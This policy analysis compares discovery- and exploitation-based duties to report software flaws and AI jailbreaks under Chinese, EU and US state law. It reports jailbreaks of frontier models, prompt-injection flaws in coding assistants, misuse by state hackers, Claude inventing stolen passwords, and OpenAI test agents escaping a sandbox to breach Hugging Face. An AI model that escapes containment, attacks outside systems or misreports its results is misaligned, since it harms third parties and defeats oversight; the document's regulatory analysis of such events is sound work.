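China chose a discovery trigger a year before the Commission published its draft. Its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which three government bodies issued in July 2021, took effect that September. Companies that do business in China must report a software flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it, even if no one has exploited it and no patch exists.

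Other provisions block most ways of bypassing the ministry. According to Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, nobody may publish a flaw before a patch exists without coordinating with the product's owner and the ministry. The rules also ban publishing code that demonstrates the attack and exaggerating a flaw's severity. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* adds that the regulations prohibit disclosure to foreign entities, though Cary and Del Rosso note that a researcher may still tell the company that owns the product. That company must report the flaw within two days, so the ministry still learns of it.

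The regulations also require the ministry to share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security, China's police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national incident response centre. CNCERT/CC runs its own database, whose entries its technical partners can see. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The partners also include Beijing Topsec, an army contractor that earlier reporting had connected with the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence. A flaw that a company reports to comply with a safety rule can therefore reach organisations that break into other people's systems.

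That shows access but not use, since the study does not trace any particular flaw from a company's compulsory report to an attack. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* goes further and presents the sharing with state-sponsored hackers as clearly established. Cary and Del Rosso conclude more cautiously that the rule gives intelligence and military partners access to flaws that earlier rules did not capture, and that these partners would be negligent not to use them.

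Evidence of actual use comes mainly from Microsoft. Its *Digital Defense Report 2022* described a rise in the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the maker can offer a fix) deployed by Chinese state groups, and called the new rule a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022), from an Australian policy institute, concluded from this that the fears of 2021 had probably come true. The article relies on Microsoft's report, so it isn't independent evidence. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

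Other causes could also explain the rise. China's intelligence service was collecting flaws long before 2021. Cary and Del Rosso cite 2017 work by Recorded Future that found signs the service delayed publishing critical flaws so its hackers could use them. In 2017 the police ministry also stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, and China then set up its own, the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that leaked chats from the contractor i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at that contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the chats, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system".

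The Ministry of State Security also receives flaws independently of the 2021 rule, through a separate database with 151 partner companies. These companies must submit a minimum number of flaws each year to keep their status. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that the companies employ at least 1,190 people to look for flaws and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Because the ministry has so many sources, a rise in attacks soon after September 2021 can't show how much the compulsory reports added. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states flatly that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. That may well be right, but the claim covers voluntary and compulsory submissions together.

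The evidence that the rule disrupted disclosure is somewhat better. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, such as factory and power plant controllers, but it published ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the ministry had been passing the reports on to manufacturers, patches would have followed and the entries would have appeared, perhaps late. They conclude that manufacturers were probably not getting the reports. One foreign company told them that it was submitting its own flaws as the rule requires but received nothing about flaws that others had found in its products, and that reports from China had fallen sharply.

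One company's experience is weak evidence, and part of the fall began before the Chinese rule existed, for a different reason. *Dragon Tails*, a 2022 Atlantic Council study, found that reports from some Chinese firms had dropped significantly after the United States put those firms on a trade blacklist. Even so, the collapse in published industrial flaws fits the rule's timing and mechanism, since a finder who must tell the state first and may not tell the public is likely to tell fewer people.

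The best-known dispute under the rule concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a very large number of programs. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool, on 24 November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

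The engineer followed the ordinary standards of coordinated disclosure by telling the maintainers, who could repair the tool, and otherwise keeping quiet. Because Alibaba had not made Log4j, Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because Alibaba lost a partnership as a sanction, which is not a ruling on what the regulation requires. Other Chinese companies would still have had good reason to report flaws before checking whether the law required it.

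A report within 48 hours of 24 November would have reached the ministry by 26 November. Investigators later found signs of attacks from 1 December, so a well-intentioned authority would have had about five days to prepare the operators of important systems. That help would have mattered because the few volunteers behind the free tool had no way of reaching all its users. But an authority with an offensive branch could have used those five days, plus the days until the public learned of the flaw, to exploit one of the most widespread weaknesses ever found.

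The Chinese experience is therefore strong evidence against a discovery trigger that requires the receiving office to share every flaw with bodies that carry out attacks. It is weaker evidence against a discovery trigger with legal limits on how reported flaws are used, which no country has tried on this scale. The EU's exploitation trigger doesn't remove the risk of offensive use, since the Act doesn't expressly ban it. But it reduces what an intelligence service could gain, because some attacker already has the flaw and the manufacturer is already working on it.

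Exploitation reports also carry a risk that discovery reports do not. Cary and Del Rosso, who oppose a US version of the Chinese system, point out that a shared database of intrusions would reveal to foreign governments which of their operations defenders had noticed. Spies with access to the EU's platform would learn that they had been detected and could switch to another flaw before investigators had finished.

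### How many reports each trigger would produce

Another drawback of a discovery trigger is the number of reports it would produce. The public CVE catalogue of software flaws added about 48,000 entries in 2025, up from about 40,000 in 2024. Only a small fraction of these flaws are known to have been exploited. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added roughly 245 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. VulnCheck, a security company that draws on more sources, counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared that year. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a practitioner's essay comparing software and AI security, also notes that CISA's catalogue covers only confirmed exploitation and has gaps compared with VulnCheck's.

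The table converts these counts into one authority's annual workload, assuming that a specialist spends one eight-hour day on each flaw and works 1,600 hours a year.

| Basis for the duty to report | Flaws in 2025 | Per day | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw in the CVE catalogue | about 48,000 | 132 | 240 |
| Exploited flaws, VulnCheck's count | 884 | 2.4 | 4 to 5 |
| Exploited flaws, CISA's count | about 245 | 0.7 | 1 to 2 |

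A discovery trigger would therefore produce about 54 times as many reports as an exploitation trigger on VulnCheck's count, and almost 200 times as many on CISA's. Assessing them would take more than twice ENISA's entire 2023 staff. If an authority looked closely at only a few, it would need a way to choose them.

These figures are rough, and most corrections would widen the gap. The CVE catalogue contains only published flaws, so it omits many that manufacturers find themselves and repair in routine updates. A duty triggered by discovery would cover those too. Some entries concern products not on sale in the EU, and removing them would narrow the gap. The count of exploited flaws is too low by an unknown amount, because some attacks go unnoticed. Exploited flaws may also be years old, so 1.8% (884 out of 48,000) is a ratio of two yearly totals, not the share of 2025's flaws that attackers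 used.

Under the EU's rule, several manufacturers may have to report the same flaw in a shared component, but each must do so only if attackers have exploited the component in that manufacturer's own product. A discovery trigger without such a limit would require a separate report from every company that uses the component, perhaps thousands for something like Log4j.

The same figures can be used to estimate the size of the store that the letter's signatories feared. The number of unfixed flaws on file is roughly the number reported each day multiplied by the days each one waits for a patch. Cary and Del Rosso cite the security company Mandiant, which found a gap of nine days between report and patch in 2018–2019. With that wait, the authority would hold about 1,200 unfixed flaws at 132 reports a day, and about 22 at 2.4 a day. Where a finder and a manufacturer agree to keep a flaw secret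 for 90 days, as is common in coordinated disclosure, those totals rise tenfold, to roughly 12,000 and 220. An exploitation trigger thus makes the store much less valuable to a thief, and somebody is already using every flaw in it.

The figures on speed are less favourable to the EU's choice than those on volume. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 29% of the 884 flaws on or before the day of their CVE publication, up from about 24% of the flaws it counted in 2024. For some 256 flaws in 2025, then, public warnings came too late to prevent the first attack. Mandiant found that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after a patch came out fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. An authority that is told only about exploited flaws learns of them when the danger is greatest, with little or no time to prepare.

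A discovery trigger could have helped prevent those 256 first attacks only where the manufacturer knew of the flaw before attackers used it, and the count doesn't show how often that was so. In many such cases the manufacturer learns of the flaw from the attack itself, so both triggers start the duty on the same day. The other 628 or so flaws were already in the public catalogue before anyone saw them exploited. For these, a report on discovery would have reached the authority some days or weeks before the flaw became public, but the authority could also have learned of the flaw from the catalogue before anyone saw it exploited.

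Cary and Del Rosso make a related argument about the United States. They see no clear defensive value in compulsory reports to CISA, because the government has neither the remit nor the capability to defend private networks and manufacturers patch quickly. But they say early reports could help if security companies could see all of them and write rules to detect attacks before a patch existed. The Chinese platform may work like this, although Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm it. The idea would require the authority to share unfixed flaws widely, which is what the signatories of the open letter feared.

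Evidence of exploitation is also a good guide to which flaws matter. For years American federal agencies set their repair deadlines by CVSS, which scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by this score alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced the score with a method based partly on whether attackers are using the flaw. EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days, can reportedly cover the same risk as the severity score with an eighth of the repair work.

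Such forecasts would work poorly for software as a trigger between discovery and exploitation, under which manufacturers would report the flaws that attackers will probably use soon. EPSS scores only flaws that have a CVE number, and it draws on public data about attacks and exploits. A flaw known only to its finder and manufacturer has left no such data, so there would be no forecast for the flaws that discovery reports are meant to reveal.

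### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

Most of this reasoning assumes that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, an assumption that AI systems have weakened in 2026. When Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June, they had the model identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the same demonstrations. Anthropic was testing a suspicion about its own model, and the test covered a limited set of demonstrations. But if small, widely available models can do this work, neither defenders nor attackers need the most restricted systems for it.

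It is hard to measure how much AI has already raised the number of published flaws, because a CVE entry need not name the tool that found the flaw, but the effect on each trigger is easier to work out. If automated searches tripled the number of flaws that people find and report, an authority would receive about 144,000 flaws a year under a discovery trigger, or 395 a day, and would need 720 specialists on the same assumptions. If attackers also used twice as many flaws as in 2025, the authority would receive 1,768 a year under an exploitation trigger, fewer than five a day, and nine specialists could assess them.

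Under a discovery trigger, the store of unfixed flaws would grow faster than the number of reports, because tools can find flaws faster than engineers can repair them and each flaw may wait longer for its patch. If the number of flaws tripled and the wait doubled from nine days to 18, about 7,100 unfixed flaws would be on file at any time, six times as many as today's numbers imply. Automated discovery therefore strengthens the case for the EU's choice on both volume and the risk of theft.

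AI systems that can find flaws weaken the timing argument for an exploitation trigger. That trigger is easiest to defend when a flaw known only to its finder is likely to stay secret until it is patched. If a researcher's AI system can find a flaw in an afternoon, a criminal with a similar system can too, and the absence of known attacks is less reassuring. The same systems can also shorten the time needed to turn a known flaw into a working attack, which took skilled people weeks or months a few years ago. The first report an authority receives would then more often describe an attack in progress.

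A duty to report every flaw would not recover the lost time, because an authority receiving 395 new reports a day could not pick out the dangerous ones before attackers did. For ordinary software, the EU's choice therefore looks more justified as a rule for all flaws in 2026 than it did in 2022, but less justified for the few unexploited flaws that would do great damage and that several parties could find at the same time.

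## Do the laws on AI already require reports of unexploited flaws?

A universal jailbreak is the clearest example of an unexploited AI model flaw that could do great damage. Neither EU law nor the laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) in three American states clearly require developers to report one when they discover it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers AI models only when they reach users in certain ways, and it was written with attacks on computers in mind. The state laws mostly require reports only after someone has been harmed. An EU code of practice for AI developers comes closest to a discovery trigger, though it doesn't use that term.

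### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act covers installed software and the remote processing it needs, but usually not web applications. Whether it covers an AI model therefore depends on how people access the model, regardless of what the model can do.

A chatbot app that people install on their phones is a product, and the model that answers their questions usually runs on the developer's servers. Recital 11 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act describes a similar arrangement, in which a mobile app needs a service that the app's manufacturer developed, and places that service within the Act. The model behind the chatbot app would then be part of the product. Under the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), the manufacturer's reporting duty extends to the remote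 part, regardless of who operates the servers.

The same model offered only as an online service generally falls outside the Act, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) and Orrick's reading of the final guidance. Medium-sized or larger cloud providers instead come under the NIS2 directive, which has its own incident-reporting rules. So the researcher's Monday jailbreak could affect a covered product when she types it into the phone app but an uncovered service when she types it into a browser. A developer that sells only online access could rely on the exclusion, but one that also offers an app would find it hard to.

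Many companies build products on rented models. Under the March draft, remote processing is part of a manufacturer's product only if the manufacturer developed it or had it built to order, and so owns the technology rather than licensing it. If a travel company's app sends customers' questions to a rented model, the model is not part of the company's product, though the company is still responsible for the app itself. The model's developer may have no responsibilities under the Act if it supplies no installed software of its own.

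The weights of an open model may not count as software under the Act. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and developers of open models publish them for anyone to download. The Act defines software as the part of a system that consists of "computer code", which the March draft explains as either instructions that a processor executes directly or statements in a programming language. A file of weights is neither, so on a literal reading the program that runs the model is software but the weights alone are not. That reading is harder to defend when a company sells an app with a built-in model, because the app can't work without the weights.

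Even if weights count as software, the Act usually doesn't cover weights published for free, because it covers free and open-source software only when somebody supplies it commercially. According to Orrick, supplying software for free can still be commercial if the publisher uses it to earn money from other services, or demands personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services might be a manufacturer under the Act, while a university that publishes one for research would not.

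The European Commission has left open how the Cyber Resilience Act relates to the EU's AI Act, and may address this in later guidance. The legislators expected some overlap. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, certain high-risk AI systems that meet its requirements also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

A jailbreak easily meets the part of the Act's definition of a vulnerability that requires a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product. It is harder to show that a cyber threat can exploit the flaw, as the definition also requires, and that the damage is of the kind the Act addresses. A Mondaq summary of the reporting rules describes an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Harmful answers from a model do not compromise any of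 these.

The Act could still be read to cover jailbreaks. It protects a product's "functions" as well as its data, and a safeguard is arguably a function whose integrity a jailbreak defeats. But a regulator who read it this way would be stretching a law that grew out of attacks like WannaCry.

The requirement of active exploitation is another obstacle, because a malicious actor must have used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks an open model on his own computer owns the system, so his use can't meet the definition, however dangerous the model's answers are. The case for a duty to report is stronger for a hosted model, because the developer owns the system and its terms of use will usually forbid jailbreaking, though a developer could still dispute the duty.

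Other weaknesses in AI products fit the Act much better. The law firm CMS says vulnerabilities involving commercial models typically arise where a company connects the model to its own product. If an assistant reads a malicious email and then sends private files to a stranger, the product has failed to protect confidential data. In July 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, described a flaw of this kind in six AI coding assistants. A malicious collection of code could cause the assistants' approval windows to authorise changes to files outside the user's project. Amazon and the maker of Cursor fixed their products and obtained CVE numbers. Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, although it had already added warnings about it on its own initiative.

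The same bulletin reported that CISA had added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A reporting duty triggered by exploitation can work for flaws like that one, as it does for flaws in any other software. But the Act probably doesn't cover the harmful text that a jailbreak produces.

### What the state laws count as an incident

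California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate AI developers directly. California's law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 elementary calculations, and it imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. California's law was already in force when the guide was written in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. Illinois's law also allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to *Policy Pulse*.

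All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories. The table compares each one with the researcher's jailbreak as it stands on the Tuesday when the developer confirms it.

| Category of incident | What must have happened | The jailbreak on Tuesday |
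|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Death or injury as a result | Nobody has touched the weights |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nobody has come to harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or injury as a result | The model answered a user's request, and nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No injury needed, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | A person got round the model's safeguards, and the model did not deceive its developer |

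No row in the table covers the jailbreak. Only the deception category can apply before harm occurs, but it covers a model acting against its developer, and a jailbreak is something a user does to a model. The category also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", so discovering a flaw that could lead to an incident doesn't start it. The law's 24-hour deadline has the same limit, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

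These laws therefore start the duty even later than the Cyber Resilience Act does. Suppose a gang uses the jailbreak to plan an attack that shuts down a hospital's computer system for a week and costs the hospital $10 million, but injures no one. Under an exploitation trigger, the developer would have to report as soon as it had reliable evidence that the gang had used the jailbreak. Under the state laws, the developer would not have to report even if it found the gang's whole conversation with the model, because the damage is one hundredth of the $1 billion threshold and the model neither escaped anyone's control nor deceived its developer.

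A real finding from July 2026 falls into the same gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model's risks, disclosed that UK AISI, a British government body, had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks before the release. *Policy Pulse* reports that some of them let the model carry out long tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, and that testers often needed only hours to develop the jailbreaks. The public learned of the finding because OpenAI published it. None of the four categories would have required OpenAI to report it to California.

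Other parts of California's law could still bring such a flaw to an official's attention. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. If a company promised there to report serious jailbreaks, the promise would become enforceable. A developer could thus commit itself to report flaws upon discovery, but the law doesn't require this, and a careful lawyer might advise against it.

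Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries would not normally cover a jailbreak that outsiders use against a public chatbot. An employee responsible for risk may go to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Kodama and Chen explain that the law protects such employees from retaliation. This protection might help if a company kept quiet about a very dangerous jailbreak, but an employee would still have to be willing to risk reporting it.

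### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has a lower size threshold than California's law. Its safety duties apply to companies that used at least 10^25 calculations to train a model they offer in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 requires these companies to report serious incidents. Under the Act's definition, a flaw counts as a serious incident only if it has led to a consequence such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights.

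The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how a developer can comply. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, while Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it meets the Act. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines for incident reports:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
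| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Grave damage to people's health or basic rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The signatory must submit another report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must include the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require far less, roughly the date and a brief summary at most.

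The European categories also begin at a much lower level of harm. One death may be enough, whereas California's catastrophic-risk category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The European cybersecurity category requires no physical harm. If the gang in the earlier example used a jailbroken model to break into the hospital's computers, the developer might have to report within five days. The Code may therefore work rather like an exploitation trigger for jailbreaks that help with hacking, but the duty to report a jailbreak that gives advice on biological weapons would usually begin only after someone had been hurt.

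Signatories to the Code also commit to giving the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and to updating it when the safeguards prove weaker than the signatory assumed. The duty to update could begin when a developer discovers a flaw. Suppose the developer had told the AI Office that its model could be released because its classifiers reliably block requests for help with biological weapons. On Tuesday its engineers confirm that the researcher's prompt gets past those classifiers on almost every request. The justification for release no longer holds, so an update seems due even though nobody has misused the model.

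The duty has large gaps as a discovery trigger, though. The developer judges whether its original reasoning still stands. If its engineers block the prompt on Wednesday, it may decide that the safeguards are again as strong as it claimed, and the AI Office may never learn that they failed. A developer also has less to correct if its first report admitted that skilled attackers would sometimes get through than if it claimed near-complete protection. That is reasonable, since the AI Office already knows about the weakness, but the office won't know which method works.

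A narrow jailbreak will rarely undermine the reasoning for releasing a whole model, so most jailbreaks would go unreported. The deadlines for reporting incidents also don't apply to updates. An updated report revises the case for accepting a model's risks, and the AI Office could use it to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness only if the signatory chose to include the details. The duty is best understood as starting at discovery, but only for the few flaws that invalidate a developer's own argument for safety. Singling out those flaws is sensible, but the developer has a strong interest in deciding that its argument still holds.

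### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, an incident that involved no jailbreak tested these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

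Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions and find it unclear whether each one was met.

The agents may have used deceptive techniques, since they got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But deception is hard to define for a machine, especially if it requires intent or concealment. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the facts public in July did not show whether they had tried to hide anything.

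The exclusion for tests probably did not exempt OpenAI from reporting, because the test was meant to measure skill at attacking a target in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with little damage falls far short of an event that kills 50 people.

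Because every condition must hold at once, Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They add that a company often has to investigate before it can tell whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk. The duty to report therefore depends on answers that the report should help to produce. This is their strongest argument, and later events support it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a California report, if the law required one, would have been due by 4 August. OpenAI, METR and Redwood did not publish detailed findings until 26 August.

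Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's voluntary summary left open, including how hard the sandbox had been to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice the breach. An official deciding in July whether the law applied would have had an incomplete account.

The European Code fits the breach better. OpenAI is a signatory, and a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. There are still arguments against a duty to report. One of the models had not been released, and the Code concerns models on the European market. The Commission was also not due to begin enforcement until August 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty did not start until September, and its definition would have been hard to apply anyway because it requires a malicious actor. The attackers were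 AI agents in a test that OpenAI's staff ran without any wish to harm Hugging Face.

American officials have since turned to investigations. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had confirmed an investigation of the whole industry. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Authorities can learn much more from an investigation than from a short incident notice, but they need a reason to open one.

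### What Arnold and Llerena would change

Arnold and Llerena propose that laws require a report whenever the information is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody had been harmed. Deception would be enough to require a report but no longer necessary for one.

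They think a wide duty is tolerable if each report is short. Where a full report would distract engineers from containing the problem, the company could send a simple notice and provide details once the problem is resolved. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymise some reports. The narrow categories in today's laws would then be used for more demanding disclosures. They also want agencies to have the power to refine the rules and investigate, because officials often won't know which details they need until something has happened.

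Their proposal covers models that developers use only internally, which current laws largely don't cover. A company's most capable model is usually not yet public, and it may run with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to risk assessments could tempt a company to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them.

Governments would also have to share the information more widely. Some state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of internal use, and Arnold and Llerena object that a warning relevant to national security is of little use if it stays with an Illinois agency. They want states to pass such information to the federal government, and the United States to exchange some of it with allies. The AI Act's Article 78(5) already allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with countries that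 have suitable agreements.

The researcher's universal jailbreak would probably qualify under this proposal, because it is a safety failure and may reveal something officials didn't know. A third variation on a known method probably wouldn't, since it would teach them little. This would limit the number of reports, but developers would have to predict what would surprise a government office, and a company that didn't want to report a flaw could always claim it was already known. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would let an agency write more precise rules and revise them as it learns. The agency would still need to distinguish surprising failures from routine ones before the first reports arrived.

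## Can a developer tell when a jailbreak is being exploited?

A law on AI models could copy the EU's test for software, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. Developers would then not have to guess what would surprise an agency. A software attack usually leaves a victim whose computer the attacker has damaged or stolen from, but after a jailbreak the developer has to work out from a conversation who was asking and why.

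### The definition applied to a chatbot

Suppose a few dozen people have used the researcher's universal jailbreak on a hosted chatbot, and the developer has to decide whether any of them is malicious. A hobbyist may only want to see whether the method works. A researcher has to request dangerous material and keep the answers to show that the safeguards failed. A criminal sends the same requests because he wants the answers, so the two conversations may look almost identical.

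Users' explanations help very little, because criminals often claim to be researchers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group whose operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes Russian-speaking criminals who repeatedly told the coding assistant Cursor a similar story. Some people are both researchers and criminals. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, one extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had also broken into.

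In biology, knowing exactly who the user is may not settle the question either. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or to weapons, without asserting that any of them intended harm. It recalls Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. A developer reading such a scientist's conversations would find no malicious intent, even though the people directing the work had it. The Act leaves open whether their intent counts.

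The developer must also show that someone exploited a flaw, because misuse can happen without one. In two of Anthropic's five cases, both involving toxins, the company's biological classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these users were working on novel compounds. On that account, the classifier worked as designed, so there was no flaw to report. The reasoning is fair here, but a developer reluctant to report could use it to excuse almost any harmful answer as one its safeguards were never meant to stop.

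For a hosted model, the "system" is most naturally the developer's servers, and a developer whose terms of use forbid jailbreaking can argue that a jailbreaker has no permission. The argument is much easier to make when the user got in with a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, because neither the developer nor the customer agreed to the access. It fails when the developer invited the attempt. For example, anyone may submit to Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, so a participant who keeps to its rules has the owner's permission.

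A law for AI models would do better to drop the reference to a system's owner and define an exploited jailbreak as one that gave someone help the safeguards should have withheld. The victim's system is a poor substitute for the owner's. If a jailbroken model helps someone attack a hospital network, the hospital gave no permission, but the flaw that let the intruder in was in the hospital's software. If the model gives advice about a weapon, the harm may not involve a victim's computer.

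A jailbreak has been exploited once the model answers, even if the user saves the text and acts on it months later with no internet connection. A log of the answer can therefore prove, before any harm occurs, that someone used the flaw. It may not prove that the user was malicious. In software, one event normally proves both, because a person who copies a hospital's patient records has shown that the flaw works and that they mean harm. With a jailbreak, the only proof of malice may be what the user does later, which the developer may never learn about.

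Logs can also be wrong about what happened outside the conversation. In the 2025 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, but Anthropic's investigation confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. A developer whose logs show a break-in still has to confirm it with the supposed victim.

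### What the developer of a hosted model can see

Despite these difficulties, exploitation is arguably easier to see in a hosted model than in installed software. Companies that sell installed programs often depend on victims to tell them about attacks. In the earlier example, the Munich company learned of the intrusion from the hospital 12 days after it happened. But every use of a hosted model passes through the computers of the company that runs it. If the developer keeps the records, it can search them as soon as a researcher shows it a method, and find people who used the method before anyone reported it.

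Anthropic has done searches on this scale. It recently examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served weapons programmes. That search started from the users' affiliations. A search for a known jailbreak would have more to go on, because the developer would have the jailbreak's text.

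A developer can also find things in its logs that no outsider would notice for years. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. Investigators have traditionally learned of such programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources.

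Attackers who develop a jailbreak on a hosted model usually fail many times first, and the developer can see those failures. One AI company trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. A software maker seldom gets this kind of warning, because failed attacks on an installed program happen on customers' machines. An AI developer loses this advantage if the attacker got a working method from someone else.

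Once it detects exploitation, the developer can also block the method and close the accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. Banned users often return. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the chikungunya platform and shared its findings with the authorities, the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

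### How long the records last, and whose names are on them

A developer can search for past exploitation only as far back as its records go. Anthropic began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy change "carries real costs for us with customers" but lets the company research and mitigate jailbreaks. Customers have good reason to object, since their prompts may contain trade secrets or personal data, and a long archive of prompts would attract thieves.

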